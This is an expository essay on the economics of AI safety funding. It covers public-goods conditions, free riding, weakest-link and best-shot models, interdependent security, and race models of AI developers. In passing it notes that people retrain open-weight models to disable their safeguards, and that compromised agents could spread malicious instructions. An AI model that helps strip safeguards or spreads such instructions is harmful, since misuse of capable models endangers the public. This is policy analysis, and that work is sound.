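Chevalier compares AI with asteroids, another threat that a country can't remove for its own citizens without removing it for others too. She roughly estimates that the United States has spent at most $3 billion to cut the ten-year risk of an asteroid wiping out its population by 1.2 in 100,000. That saves about 4,000 American lives on average, at $0.75 million each, a tenth of the value of a life in Jones's model. Europe spends about half as much per person, and other countries spend almost nothing. Free riding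 is one explanation for the low spending, but she also suggests that the public may misjudge small probabilities or regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths.

The economist Paul Samuelson set out the condition for the right amount of a public good in 1954. Spending should continue until everyone's marginal benefits, added together, equal the cost of one more dollar:

*b*₁(*S*) + *b*₂(*S*) + … + *b*ₙ(*S*) = 1

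Here *S* is total spending and *b*₁(*S*) is what the first party gains from the next dollar. A party that considers only itself stops spending when its own *b* falls to 1 and ignores the other terms in the sum. In Shulman and Thornley's example, a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 points is too expensive for the United States alone, which gains $646 billion. It is worth buying for a coalition if the other members together gain at least $354 billion.

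To see how large the shortfall can be, suppose the probability of an AI disaster is

*p* = 10% × e^(−0.05*S*)

where *S* is everyone's safety spending in billions of dollars, and a disaster would cost $10,000 billion in all. Without any spending, the expected loss is $1,000 billion. Each additional $1 billion removes about 5% of the remaining risk, so the first saves almost $50 billion and later ones save less. At any level of spending, the next dollar saves 50e^(−0.05*S*) dollars. A single decision maker who counts the whole loss continues until this equals 1, which happens at *S* = ln(50)/0.05, or about $78 billion.

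If five equal jurisdictions each bear a fifth of the loss and set their own budgets, the next dollar saves each of them only 10e^(−0.05*S*) dollars. That falls to $1 when total spending reaches about $46 billion, so they stop there, even though another dollar would save the five of them $5 together. Ten jurisdictions stop at about $32 billion, and fifty spend nothing.

| Who decides | Total spending ($ billion) | Remaining risk | Expected loss ($ billion) | Spending plus expected loss ($ billion) |
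|---|---|---|---|---|
| One decision maker | 78 | 0.2% | 20 | 98 |
| Five equal jurisdictions | 46 | 1% | 100 | 146 |
| Ten equal jurisdictions | 32 | 2% | 200 | 232 |
| One with 60% of the loss, four with 10% each | 68 | 0.33% | 33 | 101 |

The jurisdictions in the example aren't racing, agree about the risk, and know what each dollar achieves. Dividing the decision among them is enough to multiply the remaining risk by five or ten, and a race could reduce spending further. With only five or ten jurisdictions, each still gains noticeably from its own spending. The outcome is therefore milder than in the usual account of free riding, which *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) takes from the economist Mancur Olson. In that account, each person's contribution barely affects the total, so nobody has a reason to pay.

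The arithmetic fixes the total but not who pays it. Each of the five jurisdictions could spend $9.2 billion, or one could spend the whole $46 billion. If one spends $5 billion more than the others expected, the other four can cut their combined budgets by $5 billion and be as safe as before. Economists call this *crowding out*, and because of it a generous jurisdiction may pay more without making anyone safer.

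In the table's last row, one large jurisdiction bears 60% of the loss and keeps spending until the total reaches $68 billion. At that point another dollar is worth only 17 cents to each of the four smaller jurisdictions, so they spend nothing. The total is much closer to the right amount than it is with five equal jurisdictions, but the large one pays all of it.

The example also assumes that a dollar protects every jurisdiction equally, whoever spends it. Suppose instead that it protects the others only half as well as the one that spends it. Five equal jurisdictions then spend about $15 billion each, because they can rely less on their neighbours. Their total of $77 billion almost matches the single decision maker's $78 billion, yet each still faces a risk of 1%, because each dollar does less to protect the other four. Protection can therefore fall short even when total spending looks adequate.

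Companies have even less reason than countries to pay for this kind of protection. In the example, a party that would bear less than 2% of the loss ($200 billion) spends nothing, even if nobody else spends anything. A company can't lose more than it is worth, so one worth less than $200 billion would not pay to prevent the disaster just to avoid its own losses. It might still test its products to keep its customers.

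## Splitting a fixed budget where it removes most risk

Separate budgets probably add up to too little, but whoever controls part of the money still has to decide where it goes. The basic rule is to move money between uses until the last dollar spent on each removes the same expected harm, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. If a dollar would remove more expected harm at the coding agent than at the chatbot, the company should keep moving money to the coding agent until that is no longer true.

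Suppose that without safety spending, the coding agent would cause $80 million of expected harm a year and the chatbot $20 million. Each extra $1 million spent on a unit removes about 18% of that unit's remaining harm. After the company spends *s* million dollars on a unit, the remaining harm, in millions of dollars a year, is 80e^(−0.2*s*) for the agent or 20e^(−0.2*s*) for the chatbot. The company has $20 million to divide.

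| Split | Agent ($ million) | Chatbot ($ million) | Harm removed by the agent's next dollar | Harm removed by the chatbot's next dollar | Total harm left ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10 | 10 | $2.17 | $0.54 | 13.5 |
| In proportion to harm | 16 | 4 | $0.65 | $1.80 | 12.2 |
| By the rule | 13.5 | 6.5 | $1.08 | $1.08 | 10.8 |

Splitting the budget in proportion to harm underfunds the chatbot, where the next dollar would remove almost three times as much harm as it would at the agent. The rule gives the agent ln(80/20)/0.2, or $6.9 million, more than the chatbot. That gap stays the same as the budget grows, so no fixed ratio is right for every budget. With $100 million, the split is nearly even, at $53.5 million for the agent and $46.5 million for the chatbot. With less than $6.9 million, the agent should get everything.

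The smaller hazard should sometimes get money first. If nobody knew how to make the agent much safer, and its exponent were only −0.02*s*, its first dollar would remove $1.60 of harm, while the chatbot's first dollar would still remove $4. The chatbot should then get the first $4.6 million of any budget, although it causes a fifth of the harm.

In this example, each unit's harm depends only on what the company spends on that unit. When several parties guard against the same disaster, the value of one party's dollar also depends on what the others do.

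### Sum, weakest link and best shot

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three ways in which contributions to a public good can combine. Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates them with the defence of a city. If the city has one wall whose strength depends on the builders' combined work, protection is a *sum*. If each builder raises one stretch of the wall and the enemy can climb over the lowest, protection is a *weakest link* and depends on whoever does least. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, protection is a *best shot*.

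The example of the two ministers shows who pays in each case. Suppose the probability of a disaster is e^(−0.2*F*), where *F* is effective effort in billions of dollars. Depending on the case, *F* is the sum of the two countries' spending, the smaller of the two amounts, or the larger. The disaster would cost the large country $100 billion and the small one $40 billion. Acting alone, the large country would spend $15 billion and the small one $10.4 billion, because beyond those amounts another dollar would reduce the country's expected loss by less than a dollar.

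| Form | What the ministers spend separately ($ billion) | Chance of disaster | Best spending for the two together ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Large 15, small 0 | 5% | 16.7 in total |
| Weakest link | The same amount each, from 0 to 10.4 | 12.5% at best | 13.2 each |
| Best shot | Large 15, small 0, or small 10.4, large 0 | 5% or 12.5% | 16.7 by one of them |

When safety depends on the sum of both countries' spending and both ministers decide at the same time, the large country pays for everything, because its spending crowds out the small one's. Varian finds that in such cases the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost pays and all the others free ride. That party may not be the one that can do the work most cheaply. If the large country can commit in advance to spending nothing, the small one pays $10.4 billion instead, and the large one is better off than if it had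 paid the $15 billion itself.

When protection depends on the weakest link, a minister can't free ride, because cutting his budget lowers his own country's protection too. But neither country gains by spending more than the other. The small country has less at stake, so the most it is willing to spend is the upper limit for both, and they may spend far less. For example, if each minister expects the other to spend $3 billion, both spend $3 billion. Varian considers the highest of these equilibria the likely one because both sides prefer it, and he shows that they reach it if one sets its budget first and the other can see it. This assumes that they know each other's costs. Barbieri and Malueg, in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, find that when each party knows only its own costs, even the best equilibrium is inefficient.

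With a best shot, one party pays and the other free rides. Varian treats this case as equivalent to the sum, with the party that has the higher ratio of benefit to cost paying, but that is not the only possible outcome. If the small country has already spent $10.4 billion, the large one can't add the missing $4.6 billion, as it could with a sum. It would have to spend the full $15 billion on its own effort to save $7.5 billion in expected losses, so it spends nothing, and both countries face a 12.5% risk. In laboratory experiments, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the least free riding under the weakest link and the most under the best shot, as theory predicts.

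Someone who controlled both countries' money, say $20 billion, would divide it differently in each case. With a sum, the split doesn't matter, and the chance of disaster is 1.8%. With a weakest link, each country should get $10 billion, which leaves a risk of 13.5%, while giving all the money to one country would make disaster certain. With a best shot, one country should get everything, because an equal split would raise the risk from 1.8% to 13.5%. The basic rule still holds, but under a weakest link, another dollar for the country that already spends more removes no harm.

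Varian shows that when parties' costs differ, adding parties makes a system more reliable if it depends on the sum of their efforts, because the group is more likely to include someone who can do the work cheaply. If the system depends on the weakest link, adding parties makes it less reliable, because the group is also more likely to include someone who finds the work expensive.

### When every developer must avoid disaster

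A fourth form suits the case in which any developer could cause a disaster that harms everyone. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, give each developer an independent chance of avoiding one, equal to *s*/(1 + *s*), where *s* is its safety effort. The probability that nobody causes a disaster is the product of these chances:

*s*₁/(1 + *s*₁) × *s*₂/(1 + *s*₂) × … × *s*ₙ/(1 + *s*ₙ)

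In their model, developers buy *s* with computing power, and *s* can become more expensive as systems become more capable. Suppose one unit of money buys one unit of *s*. If two developers spend 4 each, each has a 0.8 chance of avoiding disaster, and the chance that both do is 0.64. If four developers spend 2 each, the total is still 8, but each has only a two-thirds chance of avoiding disaster, and the chance that all four do is 0.20. To get back to 0.64, each of the four would have to spend about 8.5, for a total of 34. An industry can therefore become much more dangerous as it gains competitors, even if its total safety spending stays the same.

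The product resembles a weakest link, but it isn't as strict. If one developer spends 6 and another 2, the chance of safety is 0.57. Moving 1 from the first to the second raises it to 0.63. Giving the first an extra 1 instead raises it only to 0.58. Under a weakest link, that extra 1 would do nothing.

A developer also has a reason to leave safety work to others. *Safety and performance with competing managers* gives an example in which a risky shortcut triples a developer's payoff but adds a 50% chance of a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing. Two careful developers get 1 each. If one takes the shortcut, it gets 1.5 on average and the careful one gets 0.5. If both take it, each averages 0.75. Each developer gets more on average by taking the shortcut, whatever the other does, so both take it and end up with less than if both had been careful.

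Multiplying the chances is right only if the developers fail independently. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) warns that AI agents built partly from the same components could share vulnerabilities, and finds only six papers on this subject that connect AI safety and AI ethics. If two developers, each with a 0.8 chance of being safe, always failed together, the chance that both are safe would be 0.8 instead of 0.64. The company's two products could also fail together because they run on one base model. Repairing that model protects both products, so a funder who treats their failures as independent will undervalue the repair.

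### How one party's neglect affects another's care

In 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland. Heal and Kunreuther (2004), in *Interdependent Security*, recount that terrorists had checked the bag in at Malta, on an airline with minimal security. It then travelled through Frankfurt and London, where nobody inspected it because staff assumed that had been done in Malta. The bag would have got through however carefully Pan Am had screened its own passengers' bags.

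Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, had already worked out how this affects an airline's incentive to screen. In their example, which uses deliberately simple numbers, an airline that doesn't screen has a 20% chance of loading a bomb that destroys its own plane and a 10% chance of passing one on to the only other airline. Losing a plane costs 1,000, and screening costs 185. If the other airline screens, screening removes the whole 20% risk and is worth 200, which is more than it costs. If the other airline doesn't screen, the first has a 10% chance of losing its plane anyway. Screening then matters only in the remaining 90% of cases, so it is worth 180, which is less than it costs.

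There are two equilibria. Either both airlines screen, at a cost of 185 each, or neither does, and each expects to lose 280. Unlike in the shortcut example, the problem here is one of expectations, because an airline that is sure the other will screen wants to screen too. A subsidy of slightly more than 5 to one airline would make screening worthwhile for it whatever the other did, and the other would then screen without a subsidy. Their combined costs would fall from 560 to 370. Heal and Kunreuther call this *tipping*, and they show that the smallest group whose switch would lead everyone else to switch is also the cheapest group to persuade.

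The effect is stronger in a computer network, because a virus can infect every machine, whereas a bomb explodes only once. With the same probabilities and nine others unprotected, screening is still worth 181 to an airline, but protecting a computer is worth only about 77, and that value approaches zero as the network grows. AI agents that exchange code and instructions are more like the computers if one compromised agent can pass malicious instructions to many others. Spending on the safety of one company's agent may then do little good until the agents it deals with are safer.

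In the product form, too, care is worth more when others are careful, since each developer's own chance of avoiding disaster counts only to the extent that the others avoid it. But a party that can protect itself completely has less reason to do so when everyone else is careful. Heal and Kunreuther give the example of El Al, which, unlike ordinary airlines, also checked bags transferred from other airlines. Firms likewise have less reason to do research when others are doing it, because they can wait to benefit from another firm's discovery. In both cases a grant to one party may lead the others to spend less, and tipping is impossible.

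### Four kinds of AI safety work

Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what their developers intend, is close to a best shot if researchers can publish it. Once someone has found a technique, finding it again adds little. Blomquist and colleagues classify breakthroughs in formal verification (mathematical proof that a system behaves as specified) as best shots. AI Impacts (2016), a research group, classifies the technical problem of controlling superintelligent AI the same way and compares it to defence against asteroids. Many smaller findings build on one another, so part of the field is closer to a sum. In either case, a funder should choose the teams most likely to make progress, whatever country or company they work in.

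Funding several teams can be better than backing one, even for a "best shot" problem, because nobody knows in advance which attempt will succeed. Suppose a team has a 40% chance of solving a problem with $10 million and a 55% chance with $20 million. Two independent teams with $10 million each have a 64% chance that at least one succeeds. Concentrating the budget makes sense when a project needs a minimum scale, such as a very large computing cluster, but much less sense when small teams can try different ideas.

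One developer can discover a safeguard for everyone, but each developer has to install it. If any of them could cause a disaster without it, installation follows the product form. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that developers could have prevented many recent AI incidents with existing methods.

Security for model weights is closer to a weakest-link problem. The weights are the numbers that determine a model's outputs, and whoever steals them can run the model without the developer's filters. If three companies have models of similar ability, a thief needs only one copy and can look for the easiest target. AI Impacts uses a table of public goods from the economist Scott Barrett that lists securing nuclear materials as a weakest-link problem for states, and securing weights is similar in this respect. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial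 Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, points out that securing weights puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage while society at large gets the benefit.

The money should therefore go to the least secure company whose model is worth stealing. Equal budgets may not make companies equally secure, since a company with more data centres and staff may need to spend more to be as hard to rob. Spreading the money thinly can also fail to protect any of them. Varian adds an attacker to his model and finds that the attacker gives up if defence is cheap enough relative to the defender's loss, compared with the attacker's own costs and gains. Otherwise, the defender spends all it can and the attack continues.

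Weight security can also achieve only so much, because anyone can already download the weights of many models. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put these *open-weight* models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. By that estimate, even perfect security would keep a given level of ability from thieves for only months. Those months may be valuable, but a funder should compare their value with the cost of the security.

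Open-weight models matter even more for safeguards against misuse. A person who wants help with a biological weapon will use whichever sufficiently capable model is easiest to misuse, so filters on the other models do little to stop him. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that users can trivially switch off the external safeguards on an open-weight model, and that people have retrained thousands of such models specifically to disable safeguards. A developer also cannot recall a model that others have copied. Before releasing the open-weight gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI found that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026).

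The weakest-link comparison is imperfect because not everyone can use the least protected model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that serving and retraining the largest models takes resources and expertise, which leaves most of this risk with well-resourced groups. Filters on a popular chatbot can still stop a careless teenager or an impulsive criminal. Against more determined users, the next dollar probably does more good if it is spent before an open-weight model's release, for example on removing dangerous material from its training data. The 2025 update cites evidence that removing this material is more robust than other protections, though it describes the techniques for open-weight models as immature overall.

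The right model for incident monitoring depends on how incidents spread and what each office can see. If a coding agent causes many small accidents in different countries, and each country's office sees only those at home, the missed accidents add up. The basic rule for separate harms then applies, and an extra investigator should go wherever he would catch the most harm. If an incident could begin anywhere and spread, a country with no monitoring endangers the others, which is why Blomquist and colleagues treat monitoring as a weakest-link problem, like disease surveillance. If several offices watch the same system and share their findings, one good report is enough, which makes monitoring a best-shot problem.

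Duplication among those offices can even do harm. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, shows that adding redundancy can make a system less reliable because the people in it rely on each other. Suppose one office would catch 80% of incidents. Two such offices working independently would catch 96%, but if each relaxes because the other is there and catches only half, together they catch 75%. It may be better to make one office responsible for each system and spend the second office's money on systems that nobody monitors.

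### Funding the wrong developer

Misjudging the form can waste most of a grant. Suppose a leading developer has a safety effort of 6, a careless competitor has 1, and either could cause a disaster. The chance of avoiding disaster is 0.43. A funder with 4 to spend gives it to the leader, which has better researchers and more advanced models. If the work stays inside that company, the chance rises to 0.45. If the careless developer had received the money and spent it on safety, the chance would have risen to 0.71.

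Publishing the leader's work would help if the careless developer used it. To do as much good as the direct payment, the grant would have to produce research that added almost 3 to *both* developers' safety effort. Good alignment research may well do that, but the many preventable incidents suggest that some developers ignore such research.

The funder would be right to choose the leader if only the winner of the race could cause a disaster, a case Jensen and colleagues also model. The chance of safety is then the average of the developers' own chances, weighted by how likely each is to win. If the leader has a 95% chance of winning, the grant of 4 raises the chance of safety by 4.9 percentage points when it goes to the leader and by 1.7 points when it goes to the careless developer. In these examples the grant pays only for safety. Jensen and colleagues study cheaper computing power, which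 a developer can also use to make its models more capable. The best recipient can still depend on whether every developer or only the winner could cause a disaster.

Choosing the leader when both developers are dangerous is the larger mistake. It forgoes 26 percentage points of safety, while choosing the careless developer when only the winner is dangerous forgoes about 3. With these numbers, a funder who is unsure should pay for the careless developer's safety unless the chance that both are dangerous is below about 11%. That conclusion depends on the careless developer accepting the money and not cutting its own safety budget in response, so the design of the transfer has to address both.

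A funder can also misjudge who needs to agree to a safety measure. Blomquist and colleagues warn against concentrating on individual firms when a measure works only with international coordination, and against negotiating treaties over measures that one organisation could carry out alone. The person in charge of the chatbot can stop it giving bad legal advice without a treaty. But if several companies hold model weights worth stealing, extra security at the best-protected company achieves little while another remains poorly protected.

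## How rivalry can reduce safety spending

Like free riding, a race gives a developer a reason to spend too little on safety, because money, staff and computing power used for safety can't also be used for speed, and whoever finishes second loses the prize. The main models of such races differ in whether developers choose how careful to be, how to divide a budget, or how fast to go. Only a model in which developers choose a safety budget can show that rivalry shrinks it.

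### The leader's safety depends on its lead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out the standard model. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. With probability *s*, the winner's AI works safely. Otherwise a disaster leaves every team with nothing.

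A team values its own safe success at 1 and a rival's at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the *enmity* between them. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The disaster could be something short of human extinction. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) point out in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that an accident followed by a complete ban on the technology would also leave every firm without a prize.

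Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard has two options. It can accept defeat, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to it, or it can overtake the leader by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is worth almost *s* − Δ. Overtaking pays if

*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, or *s* > Δ/*e*

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, the highest that doesn't tempt the laggard to overtake. It chooses complete safety only if its lead, Δ, is at least *e*.

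With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety level is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6 instead, the laggard would overtake it, because the laggard would get a payoff of 0.3 by losing and almost 0.4 by winning. Either halving the lead to 0.1 or doubling the enmity to 1 halves the leader's safety level to 0.2.

Both teams would prefer to keep their positions and take full precautions. The leader would then get 1 instead of 0.4, and the laggard 0.5 instead of 0.2. But once the leader took full precautions, the laggard could win with a safety level just under 0.8 and get almost 0.8 instead of 0.5, so the arrangement would collapse without enforcement.

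### More teams and more information

Adding teams tends to shrink the winner's lead. In the model, each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *μ*, and the average gap between the best and second best of *n* teams is *μ*/(*n* + 1). If *μ* and *e* are both 1, the winner's average safety is a third with two teams and a sixth with five, so the chance of disaster rises from 67% to 83%.

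A larger *μ* means that skill matters more and cutting corners matters less. The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster when *μ* is 4 and enmity is 1:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own capability | 8% | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 23% | 45% |

The race here becomes more dangerous as teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows nothing can't tell whether cutting corners would win it the race or only spoil a victory it would have had anyway. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut corners, but the strongest team still wins, so the winner is reckless only when every team is weak. If every team knows everything, the winner is reckless whenever the top two are close, even if both are very capable, and that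 happens much more often than every team being weak.

Adding teams usually increases the danger, but in the middle case it can reduce it, because five teams are less likely than two to all be weak at once. With an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 19% to 44% if *μ* is 2, but lowers it from 3% to about 1% if *μ* is 5.

If safety spending buys precautions, this model shows that rivalry reduces each team's spending, but not that it reduces the industry's total. When nobody knows any team's capabilities, each team chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), or 1 if that is lower. With *μ* at 4 and enmity (*e*) at 1, five teams choose 0.8 each and ten teams choose 0.4 each, so total safety is 4 in both cases. But the chance of disaster rises from 20% to 60%, because only the winner's precautions matter.

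The model also fixes each team's capability in advance. It leaves out investors who put in more money because of the race, so it doesn't cover the case in which safety gets a smaller share of a larger budget.

### When a lead doesn't settle the race

In the standard model the highest score always wins, so a tiny cut in safety can decide the race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. Two states compete to build a dangerous military technology, and each has a performance *k*, its capability minus its safety. The probability that state 1 wins is

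exp(*mk*₁) / [exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)]

where *m* measures how *decisive* the race is. At *m* = 0 the outcome is a coin toss, and as *m* grows the better performer becomes certain to win. Suppose two equally capable states both take full precautions, and one of them then drops all of its own. Its chance of winning rises from 50% to 73% if *m* is 1, and to 99.8% if *m* is 6. The temptation to cut corners is therefore much stronger in a decisive race, and the model's risk is usually higher there.

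Luck also changes how information affects safety. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the harm from close races outweighs the benefit from lopsided ones only when the race is very decisive. In their worked example, letting states see each other's capabilities is more dangerous than letting each see only its own when *m* is above about 6, and safer when *m* is lower. The warning against openness in *Racing to the Precipice* thus applies to races that a small lead can settle, and AI may not be such a race. Complete ignorance is still at least as safe as knowing only one's own capability.

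They then assume that both states' precautions affect the risk, not only the winner's, since both may run dangerous tests before either succeeds. Each state's precautions now do less to reduce the risk if it wins, so it has less reason to take them. When neither state knows its capability, enmity is 0.9 and both states' precautions count equally, each chooses only 55% of the safety it would choose if only the winner's precautions counted, provided both amounts are below the maximum. In this case, free riding lowers safety further than racing alone would.

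Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with weapons and space programmes. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 publicly showed the United States how advanced the Soviet space programme was. President Eisenhower, who had not hurried the American satellite effort, now made it a priority, and the United States launched its first satellite within four months. Soviet leaders hid their real missile numbers, however, and boasted of a lead. American planners believed they were far behind and rushed to build more. When they learned of their mistake in 1961, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

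The race to build the atomic bomb is an example of one that became more decisive. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries still published key results. By 1942 the American government could forecast how long the remaining work would take, and it greatly increased funding for the project.

These cases are better evidence about speed than about safety spending. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that American spending on safety fell relative to spending on performance as the bomb neared completion, but they give no figures. Their evidence is that the first nuclear test went ahead although the physicist Edward Teller feared that a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. By then, the project's scientists had calculated that this was improbable, so they had not simply skipped the safety work.

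### Dividing a fixed pool among more firms

The model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues is closer to a real budget decision, because its firms choose how to divide scarce resources between speed and safety. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three researchers work, each firm gives a smaller share to safety as more firms enter. If the industry's total resources are fixed, its total safety spending also falls.

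An invented race with similar features illustrates the steps. A firm's chance of reaching AGI first is proportional to what it spends on speed. If it wins, the chance of disaster equals the share of its resources it spent on speed, so a winner that spent a quarter on speed has a 25% chance of causing one. The winner gains a prize worth 100 if there is no disaster, and every firm loses 100 if there is one. Firms discount the future at 10% a year. A firm with resources of 50 that spent everything on speed would take five years on average to reach AGI if it had no rivals.

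The table gives the equilibrium for different numbers of firms. The last column shows what each firm can expect, on average, at the moment one of them reaches AGI.

| Firms | Resources of each | Share spent on speed (= chance of disaster) | Industry's safety spending | Each firm's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 23.2% | 77 | +15 |
| 5 | 20 | 26.5% | 73 | −12 |
| 5 | 50 | 27.3% | 182 | −13 |
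| 2 | 100 | 22.4% | 155 | +16 |
| 5 | 100 | 27.8% | 361 | −13 |

Splitting a pool of 100 among five firms instead of two lowers safety spending from 77 to 73. The drop is small because of the invented numbers, though Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a drop. But if the three new firms each bring 50 of their own, safety spending rises from 77 to 182, even though safety's share falls and disaster becomes more likely. So the claim that rivalry reduces the *amount* spent on safety depends on the pool being fixed. That assumption is reasonable if the firms are competing for the same scarce specialists or chips, but not if each new competitor attracts investors who would otherwise have put their money outside AI.

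### Racing for a prize of negative value

With five firms in the hypothetical race, each can expect to lose when AGI arrives, because the risk of disaster outweighs a one-in-five chance of the prize. They still race because dropping out would be worse. In present value, a firm with resources of 50 expects to lose 9 by racing, but 19 if it drops out while the other four continue, because a rival's disaster would still hit it and it would have no chance of the prize.

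Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call the number of firms at which this begins the *critical market size*. Firms have a positive expected payoff from achieving AGI below that size, but above it they race even though the expected payoff is negative. In the invented race the critical size is three, and it would be four if each firm lost 50 instead of 100 in a disaster. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the model's three authors, told UChicago Harris that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it was in the market, so the firm may as well take part and hope to win. Tan (2025) similarly concludes in *The Suicide Region* that the race can stop only if developers themselves bear the losses from ruin.

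This could explain why some heads of AI companies warn of catastrophe while investing billions in the technology that might cause it. They may sincerely believe that everyone would be better off without the race, but a firm could still do worse if it alone dropped out.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on the number of firms. Extra resources can reduce the risk when that number is below the critical size, but increase it when the number is above. The same reversal occurs in the invented race, where doubling each firm's resources from 50 to 100 lowers the share spent on speed from 23.2% to 22.4% with two firms, but raises it from 27.3% to 27.8% with five.

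Two firms that expect to gain from AGI hurry partly out of impatience. If both have more money, AGI will arrive soon anyway, so they gain less by hurrying and can be more careful. Five firms that expect to lose from it have a reason to hold back, because delay postpones the loss. But if all five have more money, the others will develop AGI soon whatever one firm does. Holding back would then delay AGI very little, so each firm shifts towards speed.

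Safety spending roughly doubles in both cases, from 77 to 155 with two firms and from 182 to 361 with five. With five firms, then, the extra money produces more safety spending, a slightly smaller safety share and a slightly higher risk, all at once. (In the invented race the risk depends only on the share. If it depended on the amount, the extra safety spending would reduce it.)

In both this model and *Racing to the Precipice*, developers also decide only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can observe each other and adjust their speed as they go, and a high enough risk of disaster rules out racing forever. A negative expected payoff doesn't guarantee a race if the firms can respond to each other's restraint.

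### What a racing laboratory demands for a month's delay

In Gan's model of three laboratories in a takeoff period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−*H*), where *H* is the cumulative hazard. The *value of a month*, *V*, is the amount by which *H* would fall if all the laboratories took a month longer. At the racing pace, *V* is 0.083, so an extra month would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%. The laboratories still don't take the extra month because of what any one of them would gain and lose by arriving a month *earlier*.

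A laboratory that arrives a month earlier would reduce safety. With *N* equal laboratories, each contributes one *N*th of the industry's hazard, so its earlier arrival would add *V*/*N* to the total. Every laboratory would then lose the same fraction of its *stake*, meaning the company's value plus its chance of the prize for commercial leadership. The laboratory considers only its own loss, not the equal losses of the others.

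A laboratory that launched a month sooner would gain in two ways. First, it would receive its payoff a month earlier, which is worth the monthly discount rate *r*, or 0.25%. Second, the head start would multiply its odds of winning the prize against each rival by exp(*κ*), where *κ* is 0.075. With three equal laboratories, that raises its chance of winning from 33.3% to 35.0%. Because the prize is worth three times the rest of the company, the laboratory's stake grows by 2.5%. This second gain is *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*, where *N* is the number of laboratories and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's total value, here one half.

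The laboratory speeds up until the loss equals the gains:

*V*/*N* = *r* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*

Multiplying by *N* gives

*V* = *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Gan calls the right-hand side the *hurdle*. A racing laboratory delays another month only if doing so removes at least that much hazard. With three laboratories, the hurdle is 3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3% a month. Under a common rule, all the laboratories slow down together, so no laboratory's chance of winning the prize changes and the whole hazard counts. The hurdle is then *r*, or 0.25%.

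Of the 8.3%, therefore, 0.25 percentage points come from discounting, 0.5 from each laboratory ignoring the harm to the other two, and the remaining 7.5 from the contest for the prize. Gan assumes that a month of delay is worth more the faster the laboratories are going, so a higher hurdle means that the laboratories are going faster.

The 7.5 comes from an assumed pace of research, not from a measurement of how hard AI companies compete. Gan assumed that racing laboratories put half of their computing power into capability research, calculated the value of a month at that pace, and then set *κ* so that the hurdle would match it. This method attributes to competition whatever discounting and the ignored harm don't explain. The calculation shows that, on these assumptions, those two forces are far too weak to produce such a fast race by themselves.

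Adding laboratories raises the hurdle, because each one has another rival from which to take the prize:

| Laboratories | Hurdle (% a month) | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period (months) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3 | 50% | 18.0 | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

Each laboratory in this model keeps its own computing power when others enter, unlike the firms that share a fixed pool. The model also assumes that at a given pace the industry is equally dangerous however many laboratories it has, so the whole increase in risk comes from their incentive to hurry. If each newcomer adds danger of its own instead, laboratories may race less hard as their number grows, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated, which go up to five laboratories.

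Rivalry raises the risk here only through speed, not by shrinking safety budgets. Safety gets 5% of computing power in every row of the table, and four laboratories together spend twice as much on it each month as two do.

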